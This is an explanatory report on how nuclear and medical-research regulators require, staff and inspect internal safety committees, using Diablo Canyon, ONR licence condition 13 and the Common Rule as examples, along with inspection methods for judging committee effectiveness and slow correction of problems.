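# How regulators oversee internal safety committees and management safety culture at high-hazard organisations

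## Internal safety committees and what regulators require of them

Nuclear power companies, airlines and hospitals that run drug trials make decisions in which a mistake can kill people who had no say in them. Most have a safety committee, an internal group that reviews risky decisions, changes and incidents, so that the managers who have to deliver the work do not make these decisions alone. The committee usually advises management, but sometimes management must follow its decisions. In several industries the law requires such a committee, and a regulator checks that the right people sit on it and that managers take notice of it. Companies that develop the most capable AI systems also have safety committees, but they need no licence to operate, and no regulator has a settled practice for examining what their committees do. The most detailed practice comes from nuclear power, much of it from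 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

### A change at Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon is a two-reactor nuclear plant on the California coast. Its operator, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), is a licensee, an organisation that may operate only under a licence whose conditions the regulator can enforce. PG&E describes how its safety committees work in the plant's final safety analysis report (FSAR), the document in which a US operator tells the NRC what it has built and how it runs it. The details below come from the quality assurance chapter of the *DCPP Units 1 & 2 FSAR Update* (2021).

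Suppose engineers at the plant want to replace a pump in a cooling system with a different model. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, determines whether the licensee may make the change on its own or needs the NRC's approval first. The answer depends on questions such as whether the change would more than minimally raise the frequency of an accident that the safety analysis covers. The engineers answer these questions in a written evaluation, which goes to the Plant Staff Review Committee, a group of at least eight senior managers who between them know operations, maintenance, radiation protection, engineering and performance improvement.

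This plant committee checks the engineers' reasoning. It records in writing whether the change needs the NRC's prior approval and recommends approval or disapproval to the manager with authority to decide. In the NRC's model rules for power plants, that manager is the plant superintendent or someone he designates; at Diablo Canyon, the equivalent post is the Station Director. If the committee and the Station Director disagree, the Station Director settles the disagreement, but the committee must notify the Chief Nuclear Officer, the vice president above him, in writing within 24 hours.

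The plant committee's minutes then go to the Chief Nuclear Officer and the Nuclear Safety Oversight Committee. The oversight committee meets at least twice a year, reads the minutes and reviews the evaluations again to verify that the changes could go ahead without NRC approval.

Much of the plant committee's work is deciding, in effect, whether the NRC will review a change before it is made, which is a narrower question than whether the change is safe. If the engineers and the committee both get this wrong, the NRC may learn of the change only if an inspector happens to pick it out of a file. A regulator that lets licensees make most changes without prior review therefore has a direct interest in how well the committee reads the papers it receives.

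Line management is the chain of people responsible for getting the work done. At Diablo Canyon, it runs from the heads of operations and maintenance up through the Station Director to the Chief Nuclear Officer. The plant committee consists largely of line managers. They know the plant, which makes them useful, but they also want work such as a pump installation finished before the next outage ends. Independent review remedies this conflict of interest by using reviewers who are not responsible for the work and do not answer to those who are.

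The NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 0305* (2026) distinguishes between independent and third-party assessments of a plant's safety culture. An independent assessment is done by qualified people who have no direct authority over the areas they evaluate and have never been responsible for them, so staff from another plant of the same company can do it. A third-party assessment must be done by people from outside the licensee's organisation. PG&E assigns its independent review function to the oversight committee, but that committee reports to the Chief Nuclear Officer, who is also responsible for the plant's safe operation. If independence strictly requires that reviewers not answer to those responsible for the work, the committee is only partly independent.

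Much of what both committees read comes from the corrective action programme, the system an organisation uses to record known problems, rank them, find their causes and fix them. A large plant enters thousands of items a year, most of them trivial. PG&E requires its oversight committee to verify that staff investigate reportable events promptly and correct them in a way that makes a repeat less likely, and to detect trends that someone who works with the plant every day might miss.

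A corrective action programme can only address problems that people are willing to report. The NRC therefore also looks for a safety-conscious work environment, which it defines as one where employees feel free to raise safety concerns and those concerns get prompt review, the right priority and an answer to the person who raised them. At Diablo Canyon, the formal channel for staff who fear retaliation is an Employee Concerns Program outside line management, although its leader, too, reports to the Chief Nuclear Officer.

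### How safety culture became a regulator's business

Safety culture underlies the committees and reporting systems but is a vaguer idea. It refers to the shared values and behaviour that determine how much weight safety gets against other goals. The term entered nuclear regulation after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, when the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advised the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it in its report on the accident that year. INSAG-4, the group's 1991 report on safety culture, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensure that, as an overriding priority, safety issues at nuclear plants get the attention their significance warrants.

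The NRC issued a policy statement on the conduct of plant operations in 1989, but it made safety culture part of its routine oversight only after 2002. That year, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. The agency's Commissioners then told their staff to bring safety culture into the inspection programme, which meant deciding whose definition to use.

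The US industry already had its own definition of safety culture, from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The transcript of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Human Factors/Reliability & PRA Joint Subcommittees Meeting* (2006) records Dana Powers, a member of the NRC's panel of outside advisers, asking the staff whether the industry would accept the project more readily if they adopted that definition. The staff answered that the definitions had enough in common for the choice to make little difference. They had kept INSAG's partly because most of the people they consulted wanted a regulatory definition to include the clause about attention in proportion to significance, which one staff member recalled as missing from the industry's text. The clause is a sensible one for a regulator to insist on because an inspector can use a ranked list of problems to check whether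 each got the attention its importance warranted, whereas there is no similar check for "values".

In 2011 the Commission issued a policy statement on safety culture, which sets out what it expects of licensees but, being a policy statement, creates no duty that the NRC can enforce. It defined nuclear safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result when leaders and individuals together commit to putting safety above competing goals. It also listed nine traits of a healthy culture. In 2014 the NRC published NUREG-2165, a common vocabulary that it had worked out with the industry, and this added decision-making as a tenth:

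- leadership safety values and actions: leaders show by what they decide and do that safety comes first;
- problem identification and resolution: staff find problems promptly, evaluate them fully and fix them;
- personal accountability: everyone takes responsibility for safety in their own work;
- work processes: people plan and control work so that the plant stays safe while they do it;
- continuous learning: the organisation looks for lessons, its own and other people's, and applies them;
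- environment for raising concerns: in substance, the safety-conscious work environment;
- effective safety communication: safety stays a subject of ordinary talk between managers and staff;
- respectful work environment: trust and respect run through the organisation;
- questioning attitude: people resist complacency and challenge conditions that look odd;
- decision-making: decisions that affect safety are systematic, rigorous and thorough.

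The decision-making trait in NUREG-2165 applies most directly to committees. Under it, a proposer must show that an action is safe before it goes ahead, and nobody should have to prove it unsafe to stop it. A committee can follow every rule about membership and minutes and still violate this principle by asking members with doubts to prove that an action is unsafe. The NRC's current manual chapter on assessing plants still refers to NUREG-2165 for the meaning of safety culture.

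### Where the rules about committees are written

Legal rules govern internal committees at US power reactors, at UK nuclear sites and in US research on human subjects, but they differ in how firmly they are fixed in law.

In the US, each reactor's licence includes technical specifications, a set of operating limits and administrative rules that the licensee can change only with a licence amendment. The specifications used to contain detailed clauses on review committees. In October 1993 William Russell, a senior NRC official, wrote to the industry groups that helped to maintain the model specifications, and enclosed a version in which his staff had struck out many of the administrative rules. The NRC's *Content of Standard Technical Specifications, Section 5.0, Administrative Controls* (1993) shows the whole section on reviews and audits struck out. The staff reasoned that technical specifications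 should not duplicate other controls, and that these clauses could move to documents that other rules already protected. Russell added that the NRC expected the move not to weaken enforcement.

Even the removed text did not require a committee. A licensee could assign independent review to an organisational unit, a standing or ad hoc committee, or capable individuals, as long as nobody reviewed their own work. The licensee had to specify the functions, responsibilities, qualifications and reporting lines whichever method it chose.

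The NRC put the same policy more bluntly in separate guidance, which said that review and audit provisions, including how often reviews take place, should move to a document that the licensee controls. The federal regulation on technical specifications still lists review and audit among the administrative matters the specifications cover, but the NRC held that the details could go in another document. The NRC's *Administrative Letter 95-06* (1995), which told licensees about recent experience with such moves, described any request to amend a licence for this purpose as voluntary.

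At Diablo Canyon, the rules for internal safety committees are in the quality assurance programme. PG&E may change the programme without the NRC's prior approval if the change does not reduce a commitment made to the NRC, and it reports such changes in a periodic update. A change that does reduce a commitment needs the NRC's approval before it takes effect. This control is weaker than requiring a licence amendment but much stronger than leaving the rules to company policy. It also means that the rules vary between plants, and PG&E's are one example.

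The plant documents draw on industry standards. PG&E's plant committee follows ANSI N18.7-1976, a standard on administrative controls from the American Nuclear Society, which marks requirements in its standards with "shall", recommendations with "should" and permissions with "may". Such a standard is binding only if a licensee commits to it or a regulator writes it into a rule. The corresponding standard for research reactors is ANSI/ANS-15.1. Their committee clauses have stayed in the technical specifications, so a university or laboratory needs a licence amendment to change its committee's composition. The test reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where fuel was damaged in February 2021 according to the NRC's *Technical Evaluation Report* (2023), has a committee under rules of this kind.

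In the UK, every nuclear site licence carries the same 36 standard conditions, and condition 13 requires a nuclear safety committee. The condition's twelve paragraphs are almost identical in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) and its March 2026 guide for inspectors, the *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*. Most UK licence conditions are short and leave the licensee to work out the details, but condition 13 sets out numbers, deadlines and vetoes.

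Medical research offers the strongest comparison. The Common Rule, a regulation that US federal departments share (45 CFR part 46 for the Department of Health and Human Services), requires an institutional review board to approve a study with human subjects before it starts. The rule covers research that the departments conduct or fund, and the Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of the products it regulates. A private company that funds its own study of people may not need a board's approval if the agency does not regulate the product.

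### Membership and independence

| Committee | Minimum members | Quorum | Members from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diablo Canyon, plant committee | 8 senior managers | More than half | None required |
| Diablo Canyon, oversight committee | 5 | Half, and at least 4 | None required from outside the company; the plant's own operating staff must be a minority |
| US research reactor committee (ANSI/ANS-15.1) | 3 | Half; operating staff may not be the majority | None required |
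| UK nuclear safety committee | 7 | 5 | At least 1, who must be present |
| US institutional review board | 5 | More than half, with a non-scientist present | At least 1, who need not be present |

The last column matters more than the counts. PG&E could fill its oversight committee with head office employees and still comply. Its clauses set requirements for competence. The chair needs six years of managerial experience in the power industry, the members need five years of professional experience, and together they must cover eleven fields, from metallurgy to quality assurance practice. The chair may call in consultants. The Station Director appoints the members of the plant committee, who advise him, in writing. PG&E does keep its head of quality verification, the department that audits the plant, off that committee so that he can judge its work from outside, but he receives its papers.

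ONR is stricter about independence. A member counts as independent only if they receive no benefit from the licensee beyond their committee fee, so employees, directors, contractors and consultants do not count. Retired staff may sit, but not as the only independent member. People from a sister company may also sit, but ONR then considers the balance of the whole committee. Someone whose firm works for the licensee qualifies only if real internal barriers separate them from that work.

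One such person among seven gives the committee little independence, and the guide acknowledges this by calling for insiders who "feel able to offer challenge" even though they depend on the licensee for their living. ONR does have some control over the quality of the members. The licensee must send it each member's name, qualifications, posts and experience straight after the appointment, and must remove anyone to whom ONR objects. PG&E's chapter gives the NRC no such veto.

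The Common Rule requires review boards to include at least one scientist, one non-scientist and one person with no tie to the institution, and the non-scientist must be present at meetings. It also bars members with a conflicting interest in a study from taking part in its review, except to answer questions. ONR asks only that members declare conflicts at the start of a meeting and have them recorded in the minutes.

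California has added the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, which none of these rules require. It reviews PG&E's operations and makes recommendations, and state officials, rather than PG&E, choose its members. A draft from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), *Resolution E-5399* (2025), would ratify the commission president's choice of candidates for a three-year term, and the state's Attorney General would then consider them for appointment. The committee supplements the two internal committees but does not replace them, because nothing in the arrangement requires its approval before an engineer changes plant equipment.

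### What has to go to the committee, and what it leaves behind

A committee can only object to what it sees. At Diablo Canyon the oversight committee has to review:

- evaluations of changes, tests and experiments, and any proposal among them that needs the NRC's approval;
- proposed changes to the licence and the technical specifications;
- violations of regulations, licence requirements or internal procedures that matter for nuclear safety;
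- significant operating abnormalities, all reportable events, and signs of an unexpected deficiency in safety equipment;
- the plant committee's minutes.

The committee may delegate some of these reviews to specialists or subgroups, as long as it reviews summaries of their work. The list of reviews is broad, but it leaves out the screening decisions made under the 50.59 process. Engineers first screen each change, and only changes that might affect the safety analysis get a full evaluation. The committees' standing duty is to review these evaluations, so a change that an engineer wrongly screens out may never reach either committee.

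Under condition 13, a UK licensee refers four kinds of matter to its committee: those that other licence conditions require it to refer, such as the most safety-significant plant modifications; arrangements or documents that ONR specifies; anything on the site affecting safety that ONR specifies; and anything else the licensee thinks fit. ONR can therefore put an item on the committee's agenda, though it hopes to do so rarely. PG&E's chapter contains no equivalent power. ONR's guidance, but not the condition itself, also asks committees to look beyond individual papers at staffing levels, outsourcing, the cumulative effect of reorganisations, the measures managers use to judge safety performance, and the safety culture. These are the areas where management weakness would show.

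An institutional review board reviews every study that the Common Rule covers and does not exempt. It must also apply a legal test, which nuclear committees mostly lack. To approve a study, the board must find, among other things, that the investigators have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits, and that the choice of subjects is fair.

All the nuclear rules treat audit as a separate job from review. Reviewers judge a proposal or an event, while auditors check whether people follow the procedures. At Diablo Canyon, the quality verification department audits the plant and reports regularly to the Chief Nuclear Officer and the oversight committee. An approved audit report is due within thirty days of the closing conference. In the UK, ONR says that licensees' safety committees should have no direct responsibility for independent assessment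 or peer review of safety submissions. A licensee's separate oversight staff do that work. The industry's *Independent Oversight Good Practice Guide* (Nuclear Industry Safety Directors' Forum, 2025) gives the main purpose of such oversight as assurance to the directors.

Reporting lines to senior management also differ. PG&E's head of quality verification has access to the parent company's chief executive if a quality problem is serious enough. The oversight committee's clauses name only the Chief Nuclear Officer as the recipient of its advice and reports. Under ANSI/ANS-15.1, the research reactor committee reports to the top level of management, above the person who runs the reactor. ONR expects the committee's chair to have a clear line to the board or senior management, and expects them to report back on what they did with the advice.

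Regulators also set requirements for committee minutes and records. PG&E's plant committee must keep written minutes that document at least the results of its required activities, and these stay within the company until an inspector asks for them. Within 14 days of each meeting, a UK licensee must send ONR a full and accurate record of everything the committee discussed. A review board must keep its records for at least three years and make them available for federal inspection. Its minutes must show how many members voted for, voted against and abstained, the reasons for any refusal or required change, and a summary of the discussion of controversial points.

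### When management says no

The two committees at Diablo Canyon are advisory. If the Station Director overrules the plant committee, the clause requires notice to the Chief Nuclear Officer, one level up, but not to the NRC. The head of quality verification has something closer to a veto and may stop work over a serious breach that could affect public health or safety. But if stopping the work would mean changing a reactor's power or disconnecting it from the grid, he needs the agreement of the Station Director or the Chief Nuclear Officer.

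UK committees are also advisory. ONR says a committee's terms of reference should not have it agree, endorse or approve anything, although it may advise that a safety submission is inadequate and recommend that management reject it. The committee's advice carries weight because paragraph 10 of the condition requires a licensee that intends to reject any of it, in whole or in part, to notify ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons.

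ONR's guide narrows this duty considerably by defining advice as only those points which, if ignored, could have a significant adverse effect on nuclear safety or lead to a breach of the licence. Anything else the committee raises is a point for consideration, which the licensee can drop without telling anyone. Without this filter, ONR would receive a letter about every minor disagreement. But the filter makes the classification important, and the people in the meeting decide it. As a safeguard, ONR receives the record within 14 days, so an inspector can see what the committee raised as points for consideration.

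A review board can block a study, because the institution's officials may not approve one that the board has not approved. They may still refuse a study that it has approved. The board can also suspend or end a study that is under way, and must then report promptly to the investigator, the institution's officials and the department. For low-risk studies, the Common Rule allows the chair or a single experienced member to do the review. That person can approve a study, but rejecting one requires the ordinary review procedure.

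ONR objects to giving nuclear safety committees a veto like the one medical trial committees have, because executive decisions belong to senior management. A committee that approves proposals starts to share responsibility for them, and managers can then point to its signature. The comparison with medicine also seems to fail in urgent cases, because a trial can nearly always wait for the next meeting, while a reactor with a fault sometimes cannot. UK licensees may arrange a faster route for urgent safety proposals, with as many members as they can reach, but ONR warns them not to use it for commercial convenience. Neither the concern about responsibility nor the need for speed counts against a veto over changes that aren't urgent, and most aren't. The case for limiting committees to advice is stronger where someone outside the organisation hears about rejections, as in the UK, than where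 the matter ends with the next manager up.

Regulators also differ in how much of the committee they approve. A UK licensee may not form one until ONR has approved its terms of reference, and any later changes to them also need approval. In June 2026, ONR (2026) reported that the company building the Hinkley Point C power station had asked it to approve amended terms of reference and arrangements for urgent proposals. In the US, the NRC oversees PG&E's committees by approving or rejecting any change that reduces a commitment in the quality assurance programme, but it does not approve members. The Department of Health and Human Services approves an institution's written assurance that it will comply with the Common Rule, and the institution registers its board, but the department does not vet individual members.

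### What the rules leave out

A committee can comply with any of these texts, meeting on time with the right members and keeping full minutes, without having changed a decision in years. The clauses on disagreement apply only when the committee and management disagree. PG&E sends its 24-hour notice only if the plant committee opposes the man who appointed its members. The UK licensee sends its letter to ONR only if the committee gives advice that management dislikes. A regulator cannot tell from a lack of notices whether the proposals were good, whether the engineers withdrew the bad ones before the meeting, or whether the members had stopped looking for problems.

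ONR warns inspectors twice in its guide that checking compliance with condition 13 will not necessarily show how effective the committee is. Under a heading about a code of conduct, the guide lists what ONR expects of the discussion: equal participation, robust challenge, no groupthink, respect for the people presenting, and a chair who acknowledges differences of professional opinion and has them recorded. These expectations are in guidance. The condition itself does not cover how members should argue, and PG&E's clauses provide for disagreement between the plant committee and the Station Director but not among the members.

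The Common Rule comes closest to requiring dissent, because it requires a record of the vote count and a summary of the controversy, but this only reveals dissent that has already occurred. It is hard to see how a rule could do much more, since a quota of objections would probably produce trivial ones. Rules can make dissent less risky by protecting a member's seat from the manager whose proposal is under review, and they can make the record of dissent harder to lose by sending it outside the company. The UK condition sends the record outside the company, and its independent member makes dissent slightly less risky.

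ONR inspectors sample the committee's minutes. The guide also allows them to observe a meeting and tell the chair afterwards what they saw.

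## How inspectors examine a committee and the correction of known problems

UK inspectors can check a safety committee against a licence condition written for it. At US power reactors, NRC inspectors mostly start by picking problems that the licensee already knows about. They check what the licensee did about each one and learn about the committee from the committee's decisions in those cases.

Inspectors follow procedure 71152, the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), the current version of which took effect on September 1, 2026. It covers the corrective action programme and any other system a licensee uses to deal with safety problems. It lists fifteen sources from which inspectors can select cases, including issues raised by safety review committees. An early version of the procedure, *Identification and Resolution of Problems* (2001), also listed these issues.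 Because inspectors choose among the sources, they can complete an inspection of a plant without selecting any issue raised by a committee.

An older procedure, 40500, was called "Effectiveness of Licensee Process to Identify, Resolve, and Prevent Problems". The NRC's *Change Notice 99-001* (1999) announced a revision meant to make it more "performance based", which the agency uses to mean judging results ahead of paperwork. The NRC's *Table of Contents* (2026) for the inspection manual no longer lists procedure 40500 in the review and audit series.

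The NRC still has a procedure for research reactors that covers the committee itself. Procedure 69007, *Class I Research and Test Reactor Review and Audit and Design Change*, dates from 2004 and applies to the larger research reactors. At smaller ones, NRC inspectors check whether the safety review committee met as the technical specifications require and whether the licensee had independent audits done.

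An inspector can use Procedure 69007 to establish whether a properly constituted committee met and managers dealt with its advice, and Procedure 71152 to establish whether problems were fixed. To judge whether the committee reviews well, the inspector needs both kinds of evidence and some that neither procedure covers.

### Choosing the cases

Before a team inspection under procedure 71152, the inspectors ask the licensee for lists of what has gone through its programme since the last one: work orders, temporary modifications, calibration failures, and evaluations of whether degraded equipment can still do its job. They pick cases mainly by risk, but also look for patterns in the lists. The NRC tells them that repeated failures to follow procedures may point to a weakness in one part of the organisation if they occur in one area of the plant, or to a broader problem if they occur in several.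 A department that reports few problems of its own may have set its threshold for reporting too high.

In some cases, the team looks back at least five years. This helps inspectors spot slow damage such as pipe erosion or boric acid build-up, which a reviewer who sees only one year's reports can easily mistake for a series of small leaks. The NRC added reviews of long-standing issues in 2003, in response to the lessons of Davis-Besse.

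Inspectors can check a committee's work in two ways. They can take a concern that the committee raised in its minutes and look for its entry in the corrective action programme. They can also take a significant equipment failure or a risky change at the plant and check whether the committee ever saw it. The second method is slower, but only it can find a matter that engineers wrongly screened out, because that matter would not appear in the minutes.

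Some relevant records are kept outside the plant's own system. A company with several plants may track shared problems in a head office database, which inspectors may read. Inspectors may also select cases from the employee concerns programme, but to protect the people involved, they must discuss a case only with staff who already have access to its file.

### Reading the minutes and the papers behind them

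Under Procedure 69007, an inspector reviewing committee minutes checks the qualifications of new members, then compares the attendance, frequency and subjects of the meetings with the technical specifications. The NRC suggests reviewing half the meetings since the last inspection in detail, up to a maximum of three, and reading the other minutes quickly. The inspector then checks whether line management acted on the committee's recommendations, particularly those on audits and events at the facility, and told the operators and experimenters concerned.

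The same inspector reviews three audits and follows up a tenth of the problems recorded in them, up to a maximum of ten. The NRC plans on about five hours for the whole procedure, including its separate section on design changes. That is enough time to notice a missing quorum or a forgotten recommendation, but it leaves little for working through a calculation that the committee approved.

Minutes alone can make a review look more or less thorough than it was. A line such as "the committee reviewed the evaluation and recommended approval" could follow an hour of hard questions or none. To help judge which, inspectors can check the version that members received, the date they received it, their written comments, and the changes the engineers made before the final version. If a member questioned an assumption in the draft and the final paper contains a new calculation, the review had some effect,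 even if the secretary recorded none of it.

The best-known case of a regulator acting on how a committee conducted its reviews comes from medical research. In July 2001 the Office for Human Research Protections, the federal body that enforces the Common Rule, suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University. A healthy volunteer had died the month before, after inhaling a drug in an asthma study. In its letter to the university, the office criticised the review boards as well as the study, finding among other things that the boards had neither presented nor discussed most new studies individually at a convened meeting. This is stronger evidence than a high approval rate, because the Common Rule requires a convened meeting for any study that does not qualify for the faster procedure. The regulator therefore did not have to show that better discussion would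 have changed a decision.

### Meetings and interviews

Inspectors may attend meetings of the corrective action programme to check that staff have recorded a problem the inspectors noticed themselves. At plants that have closed for good, the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution at Permanently Shutdown Reactors*, procedure 40801, requires an inspector to attend a corrective action review meeting. If possible, the inspector also watches a meeting between the quality assurance staff and facility management, and reads the minutes of earlier ones.

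People behave differently when the regulator is in the room, so a lively discussion proves little about how the committee usually works. A flat one is more informative, since members who want to look thorough would probably try harder than usual. The inspector can also compare the observed meeting with the minutes of the previous six. If members asked twenty questions at the observed meeting and the earlier minutes record only two in total, either the secretary leaves most questions out or the members saved theirs for the inspector's visit.

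Inspectors use interviews to reach people who never attend committee meetings. The NRC wants them to talk mostly to staff without supervisory duties, from several departments and with different lengths of service, along with contractors who have been on site for at least six months. Group interviews need a trained facilitator, and everyone in the group must be at the same supervisory level, presumably because few people will criticise their boss when the boss is present.

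The suggested questions for staff include whether a supervisor has to approve an entry before it goes into the programme, whether they heard what happened to the last problem they reported, whether they deal with some problems informally, and how management reacts when a safety concern delays the schedule. Inspectors listen for fear of retaliation, but the NRC also warns them about staff who keep quiet because a new entry would add to an already heavy workload, or because nobody fixed the last problem they reported. If several people in one work group hesitate to raise concerns, this counts against the licensee even if the rest of the site is content.

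These questions are not specific to committee members, but an inspector could adapt them by asking a member which paper they last wanted to send back, what the chair did about it, and whether the minutes record it. The member and the engineer who wrote the paper should give roughly the same account when interviewed separately. The inspector can also ask the employee who first reported a problem whether the repair addressed what they had seen, since that person often knows the equipment better than whoever closed the item.

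### Following a decision into the plant

Suppose a committee recommends approval of a replacement pump on condition that operators record its vibration every day for the first month. An inspector can check whether the Station Director accepted the condition, whether someone wrote it into the operating procedure and told the operators, whether thirty daily readings exist, and whether an engineer looked at them. A recommendation can be dropped at any of these steps while the minutes still show it as accepted.

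Procedure 69007 sets out similar checks for design changes at research reactors. Inspectors may check that the licensee tested the modified equipment, revised the procedures, updated the drawings and trained its staff. A recent example of a missed step appears in the list of inspection reports kept by TRTR, the organisation of US test, research and training reactors. An April 2026 entry for Purdue University's reactor records an experiment that followed a procedure the committee had not approved. An inspector who had read only the committee's minutes would have had no reason to suspect this, because people had acted without the committee.

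Inspectors can also fail to follow up known problems. The NRC Office of the Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, examined the oversight of the NIST test reactor before its 2021 accident. Between 2016 and 2020, NRC inspectors looked at the facility's audit files, which included reports from the audit committee describing deficiencies in safety culture and operator training. The agency did not follow up these reports, and the deficiencies contributed to the accident.

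At power reactors, the NRC is particularly concerned about repairs that move from the corrective action programme into the ordinary maintenance schedule. The programme may list a problem as resolved before anyone has repaired the equipment. If schedulers defer or cancel the work, the licensee should evaluate the effect on safety and arrange protection in the meantime. For the most serious problems, the licensee must keep tracking preventive actions in the corrective action programme until they are complete, then review whether they worked.

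### Signs of slow correction

The NRC judges the timing of a correction against the problem's safety significance, so no single time limit applies to every problem. A faulty emergency pump has to be fixed sooner than a cracked handrail, which can wait a year. An inspector therefore has to consider each of the usual warning signs of slow correction together with the problem's ranking.

| Sign | What the inspector compares | Innocent explanation |
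|---|---|---|
| Old open items | Date of the first report, the ranking, and any temporary protection | The repair needs a part with a long delivery time, or a shutdown |
| Repeated extensions | Each due date and the written reason for moving it | Engineers found that the first repair would not have worked |
| Recurrence | Earlier reports on the same equipment or with the same cause | A different fault with the same symptom |
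| Downgraded severity | The old and new rankings, who changed them, and on what evidence | The first ranking was deliberately cautious |

The ages of the twenty highest-ranked open items are a better measure than the average age of all open items, which a plant can lower by closing hundreds of trivial entries. Inspectors also need to examine extensions individually. In its 2001 version of procedure 71152, the NRC already expected inspectors to consider the justification for each extended due date, and to check for interim measures where a permanent repair would take a long time. Three extensions may be sound engineering if each has a different technical reason, but if the reason each time is "resources not available", managers have decided three times to use the money or staff for something else, and each decision should carry a manager's name.

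A downgrade deserves particular attention because it can hide the other signs. A lower-ranked item usually has a longer deadline, so an overdue repair can be back on schedule once it is downgraded. There are other ways to close a problem without fixing it. In trend reviews, the NRC suggests that inspectors look for decisions to use a faulty part as it is, revised acceptance criteria, and reductions in design or operating margin. Each can be technically justified, so the inspector has to read the justification. If the committee approved the decision, reading the justification is also a good way to test the committee's judgement.

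Inspectors can learn less from the absence of a repeat failure than from a recurrence, although recurrence seems like the most objective sign of whether a repair worked. A failure that happens once in ten years will probably not recur before the next inspection, even if no one has fixed the cause. For closed plants, the NRC tells inspectors not to judge a repair solely by whether the problem came back, and to ask whether the causes of the original failure are gone.

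How much evidence inspectors need to fault the programme depends on how severe the problem is. For what the NRC calls a significant condition adverse to quality, the licensee must find the cause and prevent a repeat, and a single failure to do so can count against the programme. For lesser problems, inspectors mostly look for repeated examples. This seems reasonable, since some missed deadlines are inevitable in a system with thousands of entries a year.

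### Signs of weak independent review

The easiest weakness to check for is people reviewing their own work. The inspector compares the names on the engineering evaluation (author, checker and approving supervisor) with those of the committee members who voted on it. An overlap is not always a breach, because a committee of line managers like Diablo Canyon's will often have one. But if the only member who understands the subject also supervised the author, the committee has added little to the engineers' own check.

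The NRC accepts that truly independent audits may be hard at research reactors with few staff. In those cases, it asks inspectors to make sure that the auditor is qualified and has enough guidance to be critical. Some of these reactors borrow auditors from one another. This costs little, but two small facilities that audit each other every year may become reluctant to criticise each other.

The NRC's procedures do not mention late papers, but inspectors can easily measure this weakness from when the papers were circulated and how long they are. Members who received 200 pages the evening before a meeting cannot have checked them, even if the minutes record that they did. An occasional late paper on an urgent item is normal, but if most papers arrive late, the inspector should find out who benefits from the timing and whether the chair has ever postponed an item because its papers were late.

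Inspectors find it harder to establish whether the reviewers offered any technical challenge. For audits and management reviews at closed plants, the NRC lists eight indications that a review was independent and effective. They include the use of outside experts, the mix of people on the team, the depth of the review, the quality of its conclusions and how promptly the licensee resolves them. The strongest indication may be findings outside the review's main focus, because someone working through a checklist would not make them.

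Inspectors can also compare their own findings with the organisation's. If NRC inspectors find problems in an area that internal auditors have just passed, the NRC treats the mismatch as evidence against the licensee's audits. An inspector can test a committee in the same way by asking a specialist to review a handful of its approved papers from the beginning. If the papers all concern equipment that later failed, the specialist will know where to look and will find the committee's mistake obvious. A random selection with the later history removed is a fairer test, but it needs to be larger because it will contain fewer serious errors.

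Such inspections may lead licensees to write down less. If the regulator uses an auditor's frank report as evidence for a penalty, the next report will be less frank. The NRC tells inspectors at research reactors not to stifle an audit system that works, and to strongly consider not penalising violations that the licensee's own auditors found. A regulator that samples committee minutes needs a similar policy, because otherwise members will take their disagreements outside the minuted meetings.

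### What a run of approvals can show

A lack of dissent leaves the least evidence. An inspector might notice that the committee has never rejected or returned a paper, that the minutes record no questions, or that the chair settles every objection by telephone before the meeting. The NRC does not list any of these as warning signs in procedure 71152, and the case for using them rests on general reasoning. The closest NRC guidance concerns departments that report too few problems, where a lack of entries is itself a reason to look.

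A calculation shows how much a lack of rejections might mean. All the figures are invented. Suppose that a committee doing its job properly would return 5% of the papers it receives, and that the papers are independent of one another. The chance that it approves any one paper is 0.95, so the chance that it approves 120 in a row is

$$0.95^{120} \approx 0.002,$$

or about 0.2%. A sound committee would produce such a record about once in 500 times. On these assumptions, the inspector has good reason to think that the committee lets through papers it should return.

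The result depends heavily on the 5% return rate, which nobody has measured. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of 120 straight approvals would be about 9%, and at 1% it would be about 30%. A record of 120 approvals is fairly strong evidence against any return rate above about 2.5%, since at that rate the chance of such a run is about one in twenty. But inspectors cannot use it to distinguish a committee that returns one paper in a hundred from one that never returns any.

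Screening before the meeting has a similar effect. If 5% of draft papers are bad and a diligent committee secretary sends back four-fifths of those, only about 1% of the papers that reach the committee are bad, and the chance of an unbroken run of approvals is about 28%. In this case the organisation is working well, and the rejections are in the secretary's files, which the inspector can ask to see. But the same lack of rejections at the meeting could come from a manager who talks members out of their objections beforehand. The drafts should help to show which happened, because the secretary's screening would have led to changes in the papers and the manager's persuasion would not.

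Papers also come in groups. If the 120 approvals were twelve batches of ten nearly identical valve replacements, and each batch was either sound or unsound as a whole, the committee made only twelve separate judgements. The chance of approving all twelve is then about 54%, so inspectors cannot conclude anything from the approvals.

Even the original 0.2% is the probability that a sound committee would produce this record, not the probability that this committee is sound. To work out the second, an inspector also needs to know how common unsound committees are. Suppose that nine committees in ten are sound and the tenth approves everything. After 120 approvals, the chance that this committee is sound is about 2% if sound committees return 5% of papers, but about 73% if they return only 1%. The inspector's conclusion can therefore depend on a return rate that most licensees have never recorded.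 An inspector could estimate that rate from the committee's own earlier years, from sister plants with similar work, or from a fresh review of past papers. The fresh review is the best of these because the earlier committee and those at sister plants may be just as lenient.

The NRC's rules for inspection reports set a further limit. Under its *Guidance for Problem Identification and Resolution Inspection Reports* (2022), written for the two-yearly team inspection, inspectors should support any negative conclusion about a licensee's programme with examples of performance deficiencies. These are preventable failures by the licensee to meet a requirement or standard. A long run of approvals is not a performance deficiency, but it is a good reason to pull ten of the 120 papers and read them closely, and whatever the inspector finds in those can go into the report.

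### The 2026 cut in inspection time

The NRC has reduced the time inspectors have to read documents closely. In 2001 a team looked at each plant's corrective action programme every year. The NRC lengthened the interval to two years in 2002 and three in May 2026. In September 2026 it also shortened the visit to one week, generally for a team of two. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2023), the version in force from January 2024, gives the earlier figures.

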